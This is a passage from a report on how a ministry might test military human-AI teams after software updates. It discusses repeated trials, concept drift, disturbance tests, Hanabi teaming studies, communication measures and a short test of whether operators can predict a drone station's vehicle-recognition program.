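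Repeated testing is the most direct answer to the carry-over argument, and Bansal's experiment suggests how to do it. Testers should measure crews with the old version, immediately after the update, and again once performance has settled. If crews needed two days to get used to a good new version, a single test straight after the update would make it look bad, while one a month later would miss those two days of poor performance, when a crew might be on a real mission.

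A compatibility score, which needs only stored video, could help the ministry decide which updates need such a trial. But it gives every new error equal weight, though operators may rely heavily on the program for open roads and hardly at all for woodland. A score of 0.95 could hide a serious problem if most of the new errors were on roads. Testers could calculate the score separately for the pictures in which operators usually accept the program's answer without checking.

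Testing after updates will also miss changes that come from the world rather than the supplier. The National Academies report describes concept drift, in which the relation between a program's input and the right answer changes over time. If an enemy started moving supplies in farm lorries, for example, the vehicle program would be wrong much more often even though it had not changed. The committee therefore wanted regular checks of programs in service, a log where users could record odd behaviour, and a workforce to maintain AI as mechanics maintain aircraft.

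Deliberate disturbances test how a team copes with situations that nobody listed. The report cites work by Gorman and colleagues, who measured the human and machine parts of a team before, during and after a disturbance in a simulator. At the drone station, testers might cut off the program for two minutes or fill the picture with snow-covered tractors, then time how long the crew took to return to its normal rate of correct reports. Two crews could have the same average rate over an hour even if one recovered in three minutes and the other in 12.

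This kind of test is useful with all four kinds of partner, since even a fixed warning system can break. Its weakness is that testers can only include disturbances they have thought of. They can still learn whether a crew recovers from several different surprises, which is better evidence of how it will handle the next one than a flawless mission would be. The committee noted in 2022 that measures of this resilience were at an early stage.

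Testers can check whether a score depends on one well-practised pairing by giving a crew a version of the program that it has never used, and by giving a program to crews who took no part in its development. Evidence from Hanabi suggests that replacing the crews with simulated operators to save money is risky. In published results that Siu and colleagues collected, one learned program averaged 21.1 points with unfamiliar programs and 9.2 with people. The tests were not identical, but the gap is large. In the 2025 study, people gave poor ratings to the two programs that scored best with a wide range of other programs.

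Testing with simulated operators could still rule out the worst versions early, because a program that can't work with other programs is unlikely to work well with a crew. The final decision should still depend on tests with the crew. *Beyond Partner Diversity* used human participants to evaluate partners designed to work with people they had not trained with.

Testers can often collect communication measures without interrupting anybody. In a 2018 study by McNeese and colleagues, which the National Academies report describes, an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time, the people in its team began to volunteer less too, and coordination suffered. A short trial could have missed this because the people changed gradually. The study also shows why measuring the operator alone may be misleading, because the operators volunteered less partly in response to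 the machine.

Researchers have mostly counted who communicates with whom and how often, and have paid less attention to what is said. Like EAST's networks, such counts would not show whether the vehicle program's boxes were right. The measures suit a planning assistant better, because it keeps a full record of its exchanges with staff officers. Testers could count how often officers question its plans and how often it gives them important information before they ask. If questions fell by half after an update, the plans might have become clearer, or the officers might have stopped reading them. Testers would have to plant errors in some plans to find out which.

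Testing what operators predict the partner will do checks the second premise directly, because an operator's habits carry over only if the partner still does what the operator expects. In a NATO working group paper summarised in the National Academies report, Boardman and Butcher (2019) concluded that people have meaningful control over a system only if, among other things, they can predict its behaviour and the effects of the environment.

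Many studies ask people how predictable a partner is without testing whether they can predict what it will do. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* had participants rate whether the AI assistant's behaviour was predictable, and the Hanabi researchers asked a similar question. A person can give a high rating and still predict badly. Most participants in Taylor's 1994 experiment failed to notice that the computer had handed a task back, but they might still have rated it as predictable. Hanabi studies could easily test prediction by asking players to name their partner's next move before they see it.

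Siu and colleagues came close to this in 2025 with a button that players could press when the partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the program played a card, 43 per cent followed a card that its own information showed was unplayable. The rest followed moves that were not obvious blunders, and some may have been good moves that the player did not understand. A similar button at the drone station would give the project team a running record of surprises at almost no cost, though the record would miss anything the operators did not notice.

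Testers can directly measure how well operators predict the vehicle program by asking them whether it would box each of 20 objects. This might take only five minutes. Testers should choose the objects so that the program boxes about half of them. If it boxed 18 of the 20, an operator who always answered "yes" would score 90 per cent without knowing anything about the program. Twelve operators would give 240 answers for each version. If the answers were independent, that would give roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 85 to 75 per cent correct. The true chance would be somewhat lower, because one operator's answers tend to resemble each other.

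Operators who predict a program well may still not work well with it. They may know that it misses trucks under snow, for example, but have no time to search for them. The test therefore can't replace a simulated mission, but it could help the ministry decide when one is necessary. The National Academies committee wanted tests with people after every "meaningful" software change, but acknowledged that the word still had to be defined. One workable definition is a change that makes experienced operators worse at predicting the program. The ministry could give them the five-minute test before each update and call in crews for a full trial if their scores fell. If a planning assistant's answers can shift without an update, the ministry would also have to give the test on fixed dates.
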